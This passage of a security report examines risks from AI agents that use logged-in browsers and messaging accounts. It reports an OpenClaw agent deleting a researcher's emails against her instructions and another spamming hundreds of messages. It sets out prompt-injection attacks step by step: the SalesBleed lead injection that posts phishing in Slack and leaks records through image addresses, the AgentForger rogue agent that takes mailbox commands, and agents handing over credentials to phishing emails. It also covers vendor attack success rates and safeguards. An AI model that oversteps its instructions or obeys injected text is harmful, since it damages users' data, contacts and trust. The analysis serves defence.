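Ana would have received a polite "good afternoon" from her colleague's account, but the text would have come from a template. A hijacked agent could write a more convincing message. In the demonstration by Lee and colleagues, the agent wrote a phishing email that fitted the user's earlier conversations, which the Brazilian malware could not do.

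In *WhatsApp compromise leads to Astaroth deployment*, Cowie describes a campaign that Sophos first observed on September 24, 2025. The attackers hijacked WhatsApp Web sessions and collected contacts and session tokens. From late October, they also installed Astaroth, a banking trojan (malware that poses as something harmless and steals from bank customers). The campaign affected more than 250 Sophos customers, and about 95% of the affected devices were in Brazil.

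Sophos treats this campaign as separate from the one that spread SORVEPOTEL's banking malware. However, Sophos lists one of the attackers' servers that also appears in Trend Micro's account of the October version. The two companies may have counted some of the same activity under different names, so adding their figures together could count it twice.

Others followed:

- **December 2025.** The SORVEPOTEL operators had rewritten their spreading program in the language Python, which made it work with more browsers. Trend Micro's *Unraveling Water Saci's New Multi-Format, AI-Enhanced Attacks Propagated via WhatsApp* presents evidence that they may have used a language model to translate the code. AI may have helped to write this malware, but no AI agent operated the victims' browsers.
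- **January 2026.** The security company Acronis reported a new Astaroth campaign. As Paganini (2026), in *Astaroth banking Trojan spreads in Brazil via WhatsApp worm*, explains, it took the victim's contact list and messaged everyone on it. Earlier Astaroth campaigns had relied on email and malicious websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Astaroth banking malware returns with WhatsApp-based worm targeting Brazil* (2026).
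- **May 2026.** Elastic Security Labs' *TCLBANKER* describes a trojan that its researchers consider a major update of the SORVEPOTEL family. Cyber Security News reports that it copies the saved WhatsApp session and messages the victim's contacts from a hidden browser window. A second module sends email through Microsoft Outlook on the victim's computer.

The Outlook module shows that attackers can use a mail program that is already signed in instead of a browser. *Warning* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, notes that messages from a victim's real account also get past spam filters more easily.

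Securelist's *A VBScript campaign distributed through WhatsApp deploying RMM software*, published by the security company Kaspersky, describes a June 2026 campaign in which criminals used several WhatsApp accounts to send malware to the owners' contacts. The malware installed a legitimate remote-administration program, which gave the attackers control of the computer. Kaspersky found victims in 11 countries and territories, with 80% of the victims in Malaysia. The case confirms the value of a trusted sender, but it cannot count as another hijacked browser session because Kaspersky did not know how the attackers had taken over the WhatsApp accounts.

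All these campaigns would have worked against someone who had never used an AI agent. Replacing a browser agent with an API credential would not have protected a user who kept WhatsApp Web open for personal use. An agent adds to the risk when it is the reason the user is logged in. SORVEPOTEL's WhatsApp component stopped on a computer without a WhatsApp session, so a person who normally uses WhatsApp only on a phone creates the session it required by linking a browser for an agent.

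### Bulk messaging as a paid service

Some people automate their own sessions. Socket's *131 Spamware Extensions Targeting WhatsApp Flood Chrome Web Store* describes 131 Chrome extensions that were versions of one product under different names. Each inserted code into WhatsApp Web that could schedule messages and send them in bulk. Socket, a company that looks for malicious software components, found them all still available in October 2025, at least nine months after the first appeared.

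Together, the extensions had at least 20,905 active users. Two listings, YouSeller with 10,000 and Organize-C with 5,000, accounted for nearly three quarters of these, while many others had a few dozen or fewer. The users were customers, mainly small Brazilian businesses that paid a monthly fee. The people harmed were those who received advertising they had not agreed to.

The company behind the product charged resellers 12,000 reais (about $2,180) for the right to sell it under their own brand. It also published tutorials on adjusting the timing and wording of messages to keep WhatsApp from detecting the automation. WhatsApp can therefore infer automation from sending patterns well enough that businesses pay for help avoiding detection.

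Google's rules for the Chrome Web Store forbid extensions from sending messages for users without letting them confirm the content and recipients. The 131 extensions got into the store anyway. Their sellers advertised the listing as proof that Google had audited the product, a claim Socket calls inaccurate.

Other extensions steal from the people who install them. ThaiCERT's *Over 100 Malicious Chrome Extensions Found Stealing Google Tokens* describes one group that took Google OAuth tokens and another that copied Telegram Web session data every 15 seconds. The Google tokens gave access to profile information such as names, email addresses and photos. With the Telegram data, an attacker could read the victim's messages, write as the victim and take over the account. In this rare comparison from real thefts, the session was much more useful to the attacker than the OAuth token. But the difference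 depends on what each token permitted, and a Google token with permission to send email would have been more useful than one limited to profile information.

### The library that linked a second device

Lotusbail was a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It was an altered copy of Baileys, an unofficial WhatsApp library, and contained malware. OpenClaw's WhatsApp channel depends on the original Baileys, not lotusbail. Koi Security, which discovered the malware, reported that the package had been on npm for six months and had over 56,000 downloads.

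The package sent and received WhatsApp messages as advertised, so a programmer who tested it would have found nothing wrong. But its author had added a layer around the connection to WhatsApp that copied the authentication tokens and session keys when the user logged in. The layer then copied every message that passed through, along with contacts and files, and sent it all to the attacker encrypted.

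Lotusbail also abused WhatsApp's device linking. A user can link a device with an eight-character code instead of a QR code, and WhatsApp normally generates that code at random. Lotusbail contained a fixed code that the attacker knew. According to Koi Security, when a user linked their own program to WhatsApp through the library, they also linked the attacker's device. The attacker could then read the account's messages and send new ones as the user.

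Uninstalling lotusbail did not end this access, because it did not change the attacker's key or remove the attacker's device from the account's device list, which WhatsApp keeps. As long as the device is on that list, Ana's phone encrypts a copy of each message to the user for the attacker's device too. WhatsApp's automatic logout does not remove the device either, because it depends on the main phone being inactive and the victim keeps using the phone.

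The user can log the attacker's device out from the list of linked devices on the phone. Koi Security recommends unlinking all devices, which is sensible because the attacker also has the session keys of the user's own program, and those keys would stay valid if the user logged out only the unfamiliar device. Unlinking works only if the user knows about the compromise, and it cannot recover messages the attacker has already copied.

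The download figure is not a count of victims, because automated systems download packages repeatedly and some people who download a package never connect an account to it. Koi Security does not say how many accounts were affected, and like the other security companies it has a product to sell. The case does show that an agent that avoids the browser can still have broad access. A program linked through an unofficial library can do most of what WhatsApp Web can, and its user also has to trust whoever wrote the library.

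### Stolen OpenClaw files and an open gateway

An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for passwords, cookies and other secrets and sends them to a criminal. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks such infections, found one that had taken a victim's OpenClaw files. The Hacker News (2026) reported the discovery in February 2026, weeks after OpenClaw became popular. The malware collected OpenClaw's folder in a general search for certain file extensions and folder names, and had no function specific to OpenClaw.

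The stolen configuration file contained the gateway token, which programs use to connect to the background process that runs the agent. A second stolen file held the private key that identifies the user's device to OpenClaw. The rest were text files with the agent's standing instructions and its memory, which Hudson Rock expected to contain details of the user's daily activities, private messages and appointments.

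The gateway token is a bearer credential, but a thief must be able to reach the gateway to use it. By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. If the owner has opened it to the internet, a thief with the token can connect from elsewhere and give the agent orders. Hudson Rock does not report that anyone did so in this case. It also does not list a WhatsApp credential file among the stolen items, although OpenClaw keeps one in the same folder when the user has connected WhatsApp. A thief could send messages more readily with that file, because using it does not require access to the victim's gateway.

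Hudson Rock expected criminals to add functions aimed at OpenClaw to their malware, as they had done for Chrome and Telegram. Some were already targeting OpenClaw users through its community marketplace. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, mentions that researchers had found over 1,000 malicious add-ons there that installed infostealers and other malware.

Luz, who works for Oasis Security, a seller of access controls for AI agents, found that an attacker could reach a gateway even if its owner had never opened it to the internet. The attack began when the user visited a malicious website. The browser's same-origin policy does not stop a page from opening a WebSocket connection to programs on the user's own computer, so those programs have to check where the request came from. OpenClaw made that check only for some types of client, and the page could identify itself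 as another type.

Because the connection came from the user's own computer, the gateway treated it as trustworthy. It approved the page as a new device without asking the user and did not limit wrong password attempts. In the laboratory, a page could try more than 300 passwords a second, enough to go through a list of 10,000 common ones in about half a minute. A long random token would have withstood this guessing, so the attack mainly threatened users who had chosen their own password.

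An attacker who got in could give the agent instructions, read its past conversations and send messages through connected services such as Telegram or Slack. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours of the report. Luz describes a laboratory attack and reports no criminal use of it. The underlying mistake resembles one that Manifold Security reported in Claude in Chrome, which accepted a click without checking whether the user had made it.

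### The missing case

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a criminal taking over a browser agent to message its user's contacts. The agent incidents come closest, but the stolen files that Hudson Rock documented are not known to have been used, and Luz documented a flaw with no known victim. Most of these accounts date from before autumn 2026, so a later case may have occurred.

A lack of confirmed cases isn't reassuring, because such a hijacking is hard to recognise. WhatsApp has no record that an agent wrote the messages, and the recipients would probably assume that someone had stolen the user's password.

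Criminals have also had little reason to attack agents, because ordinary malware can be used against anyone with WhatsApp Web open, a far larger group than the people who let an agent use it. But the malware works only if the victim opens a file on a suitable computer, while a prompt injection can work once an agent reads the message containing it. As more people connect agents to their accounts, that advantage could make agents a more attractive target. The Brazilian campaigns show that criminals will put sustained effort into sending messages from other people's accounts, but they don't show how often attacks on agents would succeed.

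### Messages sent without an attacker

Agents have also caused trouble when nobody attacked them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes the experience of Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina who started using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Boyd, who called OpenClaw "half-baked", first had it email him a daily news summary. After he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and also spammed random contacts.

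iMessage does not run in a browser, so this was not an accident with a browser session. But the agent had the same kind of access, an existing personal account with the user's contacts in it. The case has also grown in the retelling. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* has all 500 messages going to random contacts, whereas in Bloomberg's account the 500 went to Boyd and his wife. The original version is bad enough, but it describes a narrower failure.

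An API credential might not have prevented such an accident. A faulty agent with Gmail's send-only scope could still write to the same person hundreds of times. A Telegram bot could have flooded Boyd and his wife if they had both contacted it, but it could not have written to people who had never contacted it. To stop the flood, the agent's software would need a fixed limit on the number of messages, enforced outside the model.

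The Daily Star reports that an OpenClaw agent deleted emails from the real inbox of Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, against her instructions. Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, and said this had made her overconfident. The agent then wrote a message admitting that it had broken her rule and apologising, and added a "hard rule" to its memory to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting.

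That entry is only more text for the model to read, not a hard limit, and the model had just failed to follow a similar instruction. A credential that allowed reading but not deleting would have been a hard limit. The agent could still have shown Yue its plan, but she would have had to delete the emails herself.

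## Tests of safeguards for agents in logged-in browsers

Some safeguards for browser agents depend on the model's judgement, as Yue's rule did. Others depend on a person reading a message before it goes out, limits on which accounts the agent can reach, a key in the computer's hardware, or code that the model cannot override. Companies have published success rates mainly for how well their models and classifiers resist hostile text, and these figures, though precise, are easy to misread.

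### What Anthropic's 0.08% measures

According to Anthropic's help page for Claude in Chrome, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeed less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests that combine techniques known to work. The figure matches a result in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in July 2026.

The test has 129 simulated browsing situations, which Anthropic kept out of training. Professional attackers wrote the hostile text, and Anthropic selected situations in which the text always reaches the model, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page. A program checks whether the attack succeeded. The attacker has ten attempts at each situation, or 1,290 in total.

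Anthropic tested each model alone and with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. In auto mode, probes check incoming material for text that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier blocks outgoing actions that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. With extended thinking on, which lets a model reason at length before it acts, the shares of attempts that succeeded were as follows.

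| Model | Model alone | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

For Claude Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced about 400 successful attempts to one, so the 0.08% is a single success in 1,290 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.002% to 0.43%. The zeros are also uncertain, since if each situation counts once, no successes in 129 situations is compatible with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of similar situations.

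The results for the model alone matter to people who use Claude through other software, such as OpenClaw, because auto mode is part of Anthropic's own products. Those results vary widely even within a generation, with attacks succeeding about thirty times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), the browser attacks came from testing Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models. This may make the newer models look safer than they are, since an attacker who practised on Opus 5 could find text that works better against it. An older test used an attacker that adapted to the model, with 100 attempts per situation. Anthropic measured a success rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the safeguards it had used until then, and 1.4% with improved ones. The tests differ too much for the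 fall from 1.4% to 0.08% to measure progress, but the newer safeguards made a large difference in both.

When one of Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cyber or biology topics blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that 2.64% of browser attacks succeeded without auto mode and none with it. Of the 29 successful attacks, 21 were against a fallback model, including 20 against Opus 4.8. A user who picks a model for its resistance to prompt injection may therefore get a less resistant one partway through a task.

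### From one attempt to a thousand

If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.0008 and n = 1,000, this gives 1 − 0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. n is the number of attacks an agent reads, and most web pages and messages contain none. A user whose agent read one hostile message a week would have about a 4% chance of at least one successful attack in a year. An attacker who sends the same email to a thousand users can reach n = 1,000 in an afternoon.

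The calculation assumes that p is known, stays constant and is the same for real attacks as for the test. Even if the last two assumptions hold, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts ranges from about 2% to about 99% across the confidence interval for p given above.

Independence is also doubtful, and it can be checked against published results. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built a benchmark with AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The benchmark uses attacks that people devised in public competitions and measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. VentureBeat gives comparable figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from a separate test in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The "predicted" column below applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

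| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (screen test) | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rate is lower in every row. Successes cluster because some situations are easy to attack and others almost impossible, so repeated attempts on a difficult one add little to the chance of success. The 55% figure is therefore probably too high for one attacker who keeps trying the same target.

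Clustering is less reassuring when an attacker sends the same text to many people. At a success rate of 0.08%, 1,000 attempts produce an average of 0.8 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the text tends to either fail everywhere or work everywhere, the attacker is less likely to succeed at all, but a success affects more people.

An attacker can also raise p by revising the text. In the Claude Opus 4.6 screen test, the attacker succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. That model is older than the others, and Anthropic thinks such tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the test situations and try many times undetected. Anthropic's objection is reasonable for most criminals, but not for one who first practises on an installed copy, as Zenity's researchers did with Atlas.

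### Figures for GPT and Gemini models

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack others. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the GPT-5.6 model Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's standing instructions. A browser agent mostly faces indirect attacks, in which the hostile text comes from a web page or an email. These succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the variant Terra and 2.94% against the variant Luna.

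Gray Swan's benchmark ranks the three models in the opposite order. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

In the September results, attackers beat Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. It was the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0%. Anthropic published this comparison itself, and Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

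The benchmark covers coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen, but has no separate browser category. Operating a computer through its screen is the closest category to clicking through WhatsApp Web. In that category, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases, about four times their overall success rate against the model.

Scores also change as attackers learn. Claude Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added nine situations and 670 attacks. The two tests treated fallbacks differently, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise. None of these figures cover the newer models that all three companies have since released.

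*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes prompt injection as "approaching solved" and says it is safe in practice to assume that an agent will not fall for an injection, but warns that this could change at any time. Others doubt that training can solve the problem. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who called the underlying technology "probabilistic, opaque, and easy to steer in subtle ways". The 2026 figures are good evidence that known attacks now fail far more often against the best-protected products, but weaker evidence about a new attack by someone who has studied one product closely.

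### Asking the user before sending

With a confirmation step, the agent prepares a message, then waits for the user to read the recipient and text and approve it. This can catch ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, but only if the software detects that the action needs approval and the user notices when something is wrong.

Some products now ask for the user's approval less often. On most paid plans, the Claude in Chrome side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, and its default setting is "Automatically approve". Under this setting, Claude screens its own actions, carries out those it considers low-risk, and blocks or pauses the others. The user can switch to "Manually approve" to review each action. Anthropic's examples of actions that need confirmation include downloading a file and entering sensitive information, but not sending a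 message. Auto mode has also become the default in Claude Code.

The best published results therefore come from a configuration in which the user sees few of the agent's actions before they happen. Anthropic has published no success rate for manual approval, so it is unknown whether a careful user would do better or worse than the classifier.

Google's agent in Chrome, which runs on its Gemini models, asks for confirmation more often. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the agent "will try to pause" before it sends a message or makes a purchase, and then asks for permission or has the user complete the step. The wording is cautious because classifiers help decide which actions are sensitive. In August 2026, Berschadski (2026) listed a mass email in *Future Mode Part 2* among the actions for which Chrome requires explicit approval. Three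 short WhatsApp messages are less obviously a critical step that would need approval. OpenAI's Atlas had a "Watch mode" that required confirmation before the agent sent messages, but Zenity Labs persuaded the agent that the user had already agreed.

People may also stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless, an effect known as habituation. To send each message in the meeting example, the agent clicks the search field, types a name, opens the chat, types the text and presses Enter. If the user reviews every action, three messages produce fifteen prompts, only three of which concern sending. Prompting only before each send would require much less attention and show the user the actions that matter. But the vendors' tests measure how models respond to attacks, not how people respond to repeated prompts, so they don't measure how often this safeguard works.

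Even an attentive user can approve the wrong action. In Zenity's attack on Google Drive, the user approved a plan that looked reasonable, and Hossen's agents often recommended the unauthorised approval to the user as a next step. A useful approval prompt shows the actual recipient and the full text, and ordinary software takes both from the page because a hijacked model could describe them falsely. The prompt also has to appear before any data leaves. An agent that opens a web address with private text in it sends that text to the site's owner without composing a message.

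### Fewer accounts within reach

A hijacked agent can misuse only the accounts it can reach. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. A company's administrator can also restrict Claude to an allowlist of approved sites. Perplexity has a setting that blocks its agent on chosen sites.

These measures have no attack success rate, but one matters less here because they limit what the agent can access. If the agent's profile has never been signed in to Gmail, no wording can make the user's inbox appear there. This reduces S in the formula given earlier for a session's reach, but S grows again if the user signs in to another site for convenience.

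An agent that handles messages can be attacked even when its browser profile is signed in to only one site. If that site is WhatsApp, a payslip in the user's Gmail is safe but the user's conversations are not, because strangers' messages arrive in the same account that the agent can read and send from.

Running an agent logged out gives the strongest protection but is the least useful safeguard for sending messages. Atlas offered a mode in which the agent worked without the user's logins. An agent could research a restaurant that way, but it could not message anyone from the user's account. Anthropic recommends avoiding sites with content from unknown people, and strongly advises against letting Claude act on sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this general advice also rules out WhatsApp, Slack and most mailboxes.

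The examples Anthropic and Google give of sites restricted by default don't include personal messaging. Claude in Chrome blocks pornography and pirated content, and asks before it opens financial sites. Chrome asks before its agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information.

Chrome fills in stored passwords without giving the model direct access to them, as in Anthropic's arrangement with 1Password. The user must also confirm before the agent signs in with Google Password Manager. This limits how S grows, because text on a page cannot make the agent sign in to another account with a saved password unless the user agrees.

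### Chrome's limits on origins

Google's design tries to limit which sites the agent can reach for each task, without a new profile. Parker describes one set of origins where the agent may read content and another where it may read, click and type. A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the user's task. It receives no web content, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly. If an embedded frame comes from an origin outside both sets, the browser does not show its content to the model.

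Suppose the user asks the agent to take the new meeting time from an email that is already open and send it on WhatsApp. Gmail could be read-only and WhatsApp writable. The agent then could not send email or open Slack, but a hijacker could still copy the email's contents into a WhatsApp chat, because data may go from any readable origin to any writable one.

If the agent has to find the email first, it must click and type in Gmail, so Gmail has to be writable. The permission then covers the compose window as well as the search box, because both belong to the same origin. Permissions set by origin can therefore separate one website from another, but they are too coarse to separate searching from composing within a mailbox.

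Google first shipped only the part of the design that tracked which origins the agent could write to. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini could read frames from other sites, which suggests that the stricter rule on reading was not yet in force for the features they tested. In August 2026, Berschadski wrote that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but did not mention separate rules for reading and writing.

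Chrome also has a "User Alignment Critic", a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, not the untrusted page, and can veto actions it classifies as unrelated to the task. It should easily reject forwarding a payslip when the user asked to announce a meeting, but a message to Ana with the wrong time would be harder to catch. If the agent took the time from a forged email, the message would still match the user's goal, and the critic would not have access to the email.

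The critic and the gating function both rely on judgement, although the browser enforces the result. Google tests them with automatically generated hostile sites and uses the attack success rate to guide its engineers, but Parker does not give the rate. Outside evidence is mixed. Gemini refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple instructions, but Zenity got it to delete servers in a user's cloud account.

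### Stealing a session and using it in place

Recent security work in Chrome deals mostly with thieves who copy a session to another computer, not with attackers who hijack an agent and use the session in the user's own browser.

Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe a method that makes stolen cookies expire quickly:

1. When the user signs in, Chrome creates a pair of keys in the computer's security chip and gives the public key to the website. The private key cannot leave the machine.
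2. The website issues a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. To get the next cookie, Chrome has to prove to the website that it still holds the private key.
4. A thief can use a stolen cookie until it expires but cannot renew it.

The method became publicly available in April 2026 for Chrome 146 on Windows, with macOS to follow. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on May 28 that it was generally available on Windows and on by default for users of Google Workspace, its paid office service. Other websites have to add support on their own servers. Google reported a significant reduction in theft of the sessions it protected this way but gave no figure.

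None of this hinders a hijacked agent. When the agent clicks Send in Gmail, the request comes from the browser on the user's machine, and Chrome renews the cookie as it would for the user. The same is true of the script that Zenity Labs ran inside Gmail through Claude in Chrome. Binding would not have stopped the Slack takeover in that attack either, because the sign-in took place on the attacker's machine and binding would have tied the new session to that machine.

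The protection applies only to cookies, so it does not cover the file where the Baileys library keeps its WhatsApp keys, or a Slack token in a configuration file. A thief who copies such secrets can use them as before.

Chrome's restrictions on remote debugging address a related danger, that other programs on the computer might take control of the browser. Since version 136, released in 2025, Chrome has ignored the command-line switches for remote debugging when they apply to the user's default profile folder. A program must use the newer route, with its consent prompt, to attach to the everyday browser. The rule doesn't protect a copy of the default folder, such as the one the Water Saci malware made. Neither the rule nor the prompt limits what an agent does once the user has given it access.

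### Limits in code

Hard limits have the best record in direct tests, as with Hossen's server and Atlas's block on Amazon's purchase button, though each blocks only what it was written to block. Chrome has a hard limit to prevent data leaking through the web addresses that a model opens. Parker says that a fixed check restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. The check would block an address containing text from the user's payslip, regardless of why the model tried to open it. It does not apply to text that the agent types into a message.

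According to Berschadski, the paid version of Chrome for businesses inspects the data an agent transfers and can block personal or financial information from reaching public AI services. It also applies an employee's access rights to the agent, but this doesn't stop an attacker who wants something the employee is allowed to see. Chrome's history labels pages that the agent opened in the background as agent actions. This gives an investigator some evidence on the user's computer of whether the user or the agent acted, but WhatsApp and Slack don't receive the label.

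A list of permitted recipients would be more useful for messaging, but it is hard to enforce in a browser. An official API receives the recipient and the text together, so a few lines of code can check the recipient against the list. A browser agent sends the command "press Enter", which doesn't include the recipient, so the software has to identify the open chat from the page, and WhatsApp can change the page's layout at any time. The right chat also has to stay open until the key is pressed. OpenClaw acknowledges a small gap of this kind in its existing-session mode. Chrome's tool identifies pages by number, so if the browser replaces its set of pages between two commands, an action can land on the wrong page.

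WhatsApp's servers could check recipients more reliably, but only with an authority envelope like Hossen's. A fixed limit on the number of messages, which Boyd's agent needed, is easier to enforce. The agent's software wouldn't need to understand the page to allow only three presses of Enter in WhatsApp, but it would also have to block the Send button and any script that sends messages.

### The meeting messages under attack

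Suppose the agent is about to use the user's everyday browser to message Ana, Ben and Chloe about Thursday's meeting. The table shows how each safeguard would affect three attacks: a WhatsApp message in which a stranger asks for the user's payslip from Gmail, planted instructions for the agent to message every contact, and malware that copies the user's login cookies to another computer.

| Safeguard | Payslip from Gmail | Message to every contact | Copied cookies |
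|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and classifiers | Stop most known attacks | Stop most known attacks | No effect |
| Confirmation before each send | User can refuse, if the prompt shows the recipient and attachment | User can refuse | No effect |
| Separate profile with only WhatsApp | Gmail is out of reach | No effect | No effect on the everyday profile |
| Device-bound session | No effect | No effect | Copy soon expires, on sites that support the method |
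| Recipient list enforced in code | Blocks the outside address, if the check covers Gmail | Blocks everyone except the three colleagues | No effect |

A separate browser profile and a confirmation before each send would address most of these risks with little extra work for the user, who links one more device to WhatsApp and reads three short messages. If the new time is in an email, the user also has to copy it into the request, because the agent can no longer open Gmail.

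A hijacker could still make the agent read old WhatsApp chats, and their text would then go to the company that runs the model. The hijacker would have trouble sending the text anywhere else without the user seeing it. The hijacker could also change "four" to "five" in the message to Ana. All three people are on the recipient list and a classifier would not flag the sentence, so the user would have to notice the wrong number before approving the message.

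## How agents connected through official interfaces have failed

The user in the meeting example could give the agent an API credential instead of a logged-in browser. Since 2025, researchers and criminals have attacked enough agents and programs with such credentials to provide evidence of how much that would help. In some cases, a model followed an attacker's text, as also happens with browser agents. In others, the software accepted instructions from the wrong person, or a thief copied the credential and used it without a model.

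### Phishing in Slack under Agentforce's name

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work on a company's customer records. It can also post in Slack, which Salesforce owns. In September 2026, Zenity Labs published a group of attacks on it under the name SalesBleed. They began with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that stores enquiries from a public web form as "leads", or possible customers. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, describes the Slack attack:

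1. The attacker submits an enquiry that contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. Salesforce stores it as an ordinary lead.
3. An employee later asks Agentforce to process the lead, and the agent treats the text as part of its task.
4. The agent uses an action called "Reply to a Slack Thread" to post a phishing message in a work discussion.

The attacker did not need a Salesforce account or a stolen password. Agentforce could post without asking the employee, and colleagues could not clearly see who had triggered it. The message appeared under Agentforce's name, according to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* lists the attack as "anonymous phishing".

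Agentforce's message showed the agent's name but not the employee's, whereas a message sent through a browser session would have shown only the employee's. An investigator needs to identify both the employee and the agent. Colleagues were used to seeing the agent in Slack and had reason to trust it, so its name did not warn them.

In the researchers' test environment, the hijacked agent could also read customer records in the Accounts table, in addition to leads. It could put company names and deal sizes into the web address of an image, and when the employee's browser loaded the image, the data went to the attacker's server. Salesforce filtered addresses on unapproved domains, but the filter mishandled some domain endings and character sequences. Data could also leak through Slack, which automatically fetches linked pages to build previews. The agent could tell the employee that a security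 policy had blocked the content after the data had been sent. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, quotes the researchers' warning that the injected text could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach.

The attacker had not stolen a credential, so revoking one would have stopped the attack only by shutting the agent out for everyone. The hostile lead stayed in the database, and each new request about it could trigger the instructions again, so Salesforce had to change the product. Zenity Labs reported the problems on June 1. On August 19 it confirmed that the filter had been repaired, on August 20 that attribution in Slack was clear, and on September 21 that the agent required confirmation before posting. 三村 found no public evidence that criminals had used the attack.

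### A forged agent with an employee's connectors

OpenAI's workspace agents carry out tasks for a ChatGPT user through connectors, and can run on a schedule with no browser tab open. Zenity Labs found that an attacker could use a ChatGPT link to create one of these agents without an employee's knowledge. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes the flaw, AgentForger, as a form of cross-site request forgery that exploited an overly permissive parameter in ChatGPT's agent builder. When the employee clicked the link, ChatGPT built, authorised, published and scheduled an agent with the attacker's instructions. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, the new agent inherited access to the applications the employee had already authorised.

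Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes a demonstration in which the agent checked the victim's mailbox every five minutes for emails from the attacker with subjects beginning "TASK", carried out the orders and emailed back the results. It mapped the company's people and projects. It found a merger term sheet and a file with employees' pay in Google Drive, SharePoint and Outlook, and collected passwords from Slack messages. It also messaged a Microsoft Teams group from the victim's account, asking everyone to confirm their login on a fake Microsoft page.

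All of this went through official connectors. If an agent holds credentials for the accounts a₁ to aₖ, its reach is

Reach(connectors) = G(a₁) ∪ G(a₂) ∪ … ∪ G(aₖ).

Each connector's scope may permit less than a browser session on the same site would. But the agent's combined access grows with every connector, and an employee who has connected mail, files, calendar and two chat services has given the agent much of the access it would have through a logged-in browser. The connectors also didn't give the agent a separate identity, because the Teams message was sent as the victim.

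The forged agent was worse than a hijacked browser in one respect, because it kept accepting commands with no browser window open. Closing the browser would have stopped a browser agent. The victim had little reason to look for the forged agent.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on June 8, 2026, four days after the report. It could act quickly because a forged request is a conventional software fault with known remedies, unlike the prompt injection that Zenity Labs had used against Atlas. The fix would not remove an agent that someone had already created through the flaw. The employee or an administrator would have to find and delete the agent, or disconnect the applications.

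### Emails that simply asked

*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), a study by the data security company Varonis, tested whether ordinary phishing works on an agent that handles email. The researchers gave OpenClaw its own Gmail inbox, filled with invented business documents and credentials. One agent read each email and planned a response, and another carried it out using a web browser, a command line and Google's official interfaces. The researchers tried two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two sets of standing instructions. The "generic" set covered only productivity, while the "strict" set also told the agent to beware of phishing and verify senders.

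| Email to the agent | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Dan", the team leader, needs credentials for a test system during an emergency | Sent the credentials | Sent the credentials |
| A colleague working from home needs the week's customer export | Sent the export | Sent the export |
| A gift card is waiting behind a link | Opened the page and entered invented data, then refused | Refused at once |
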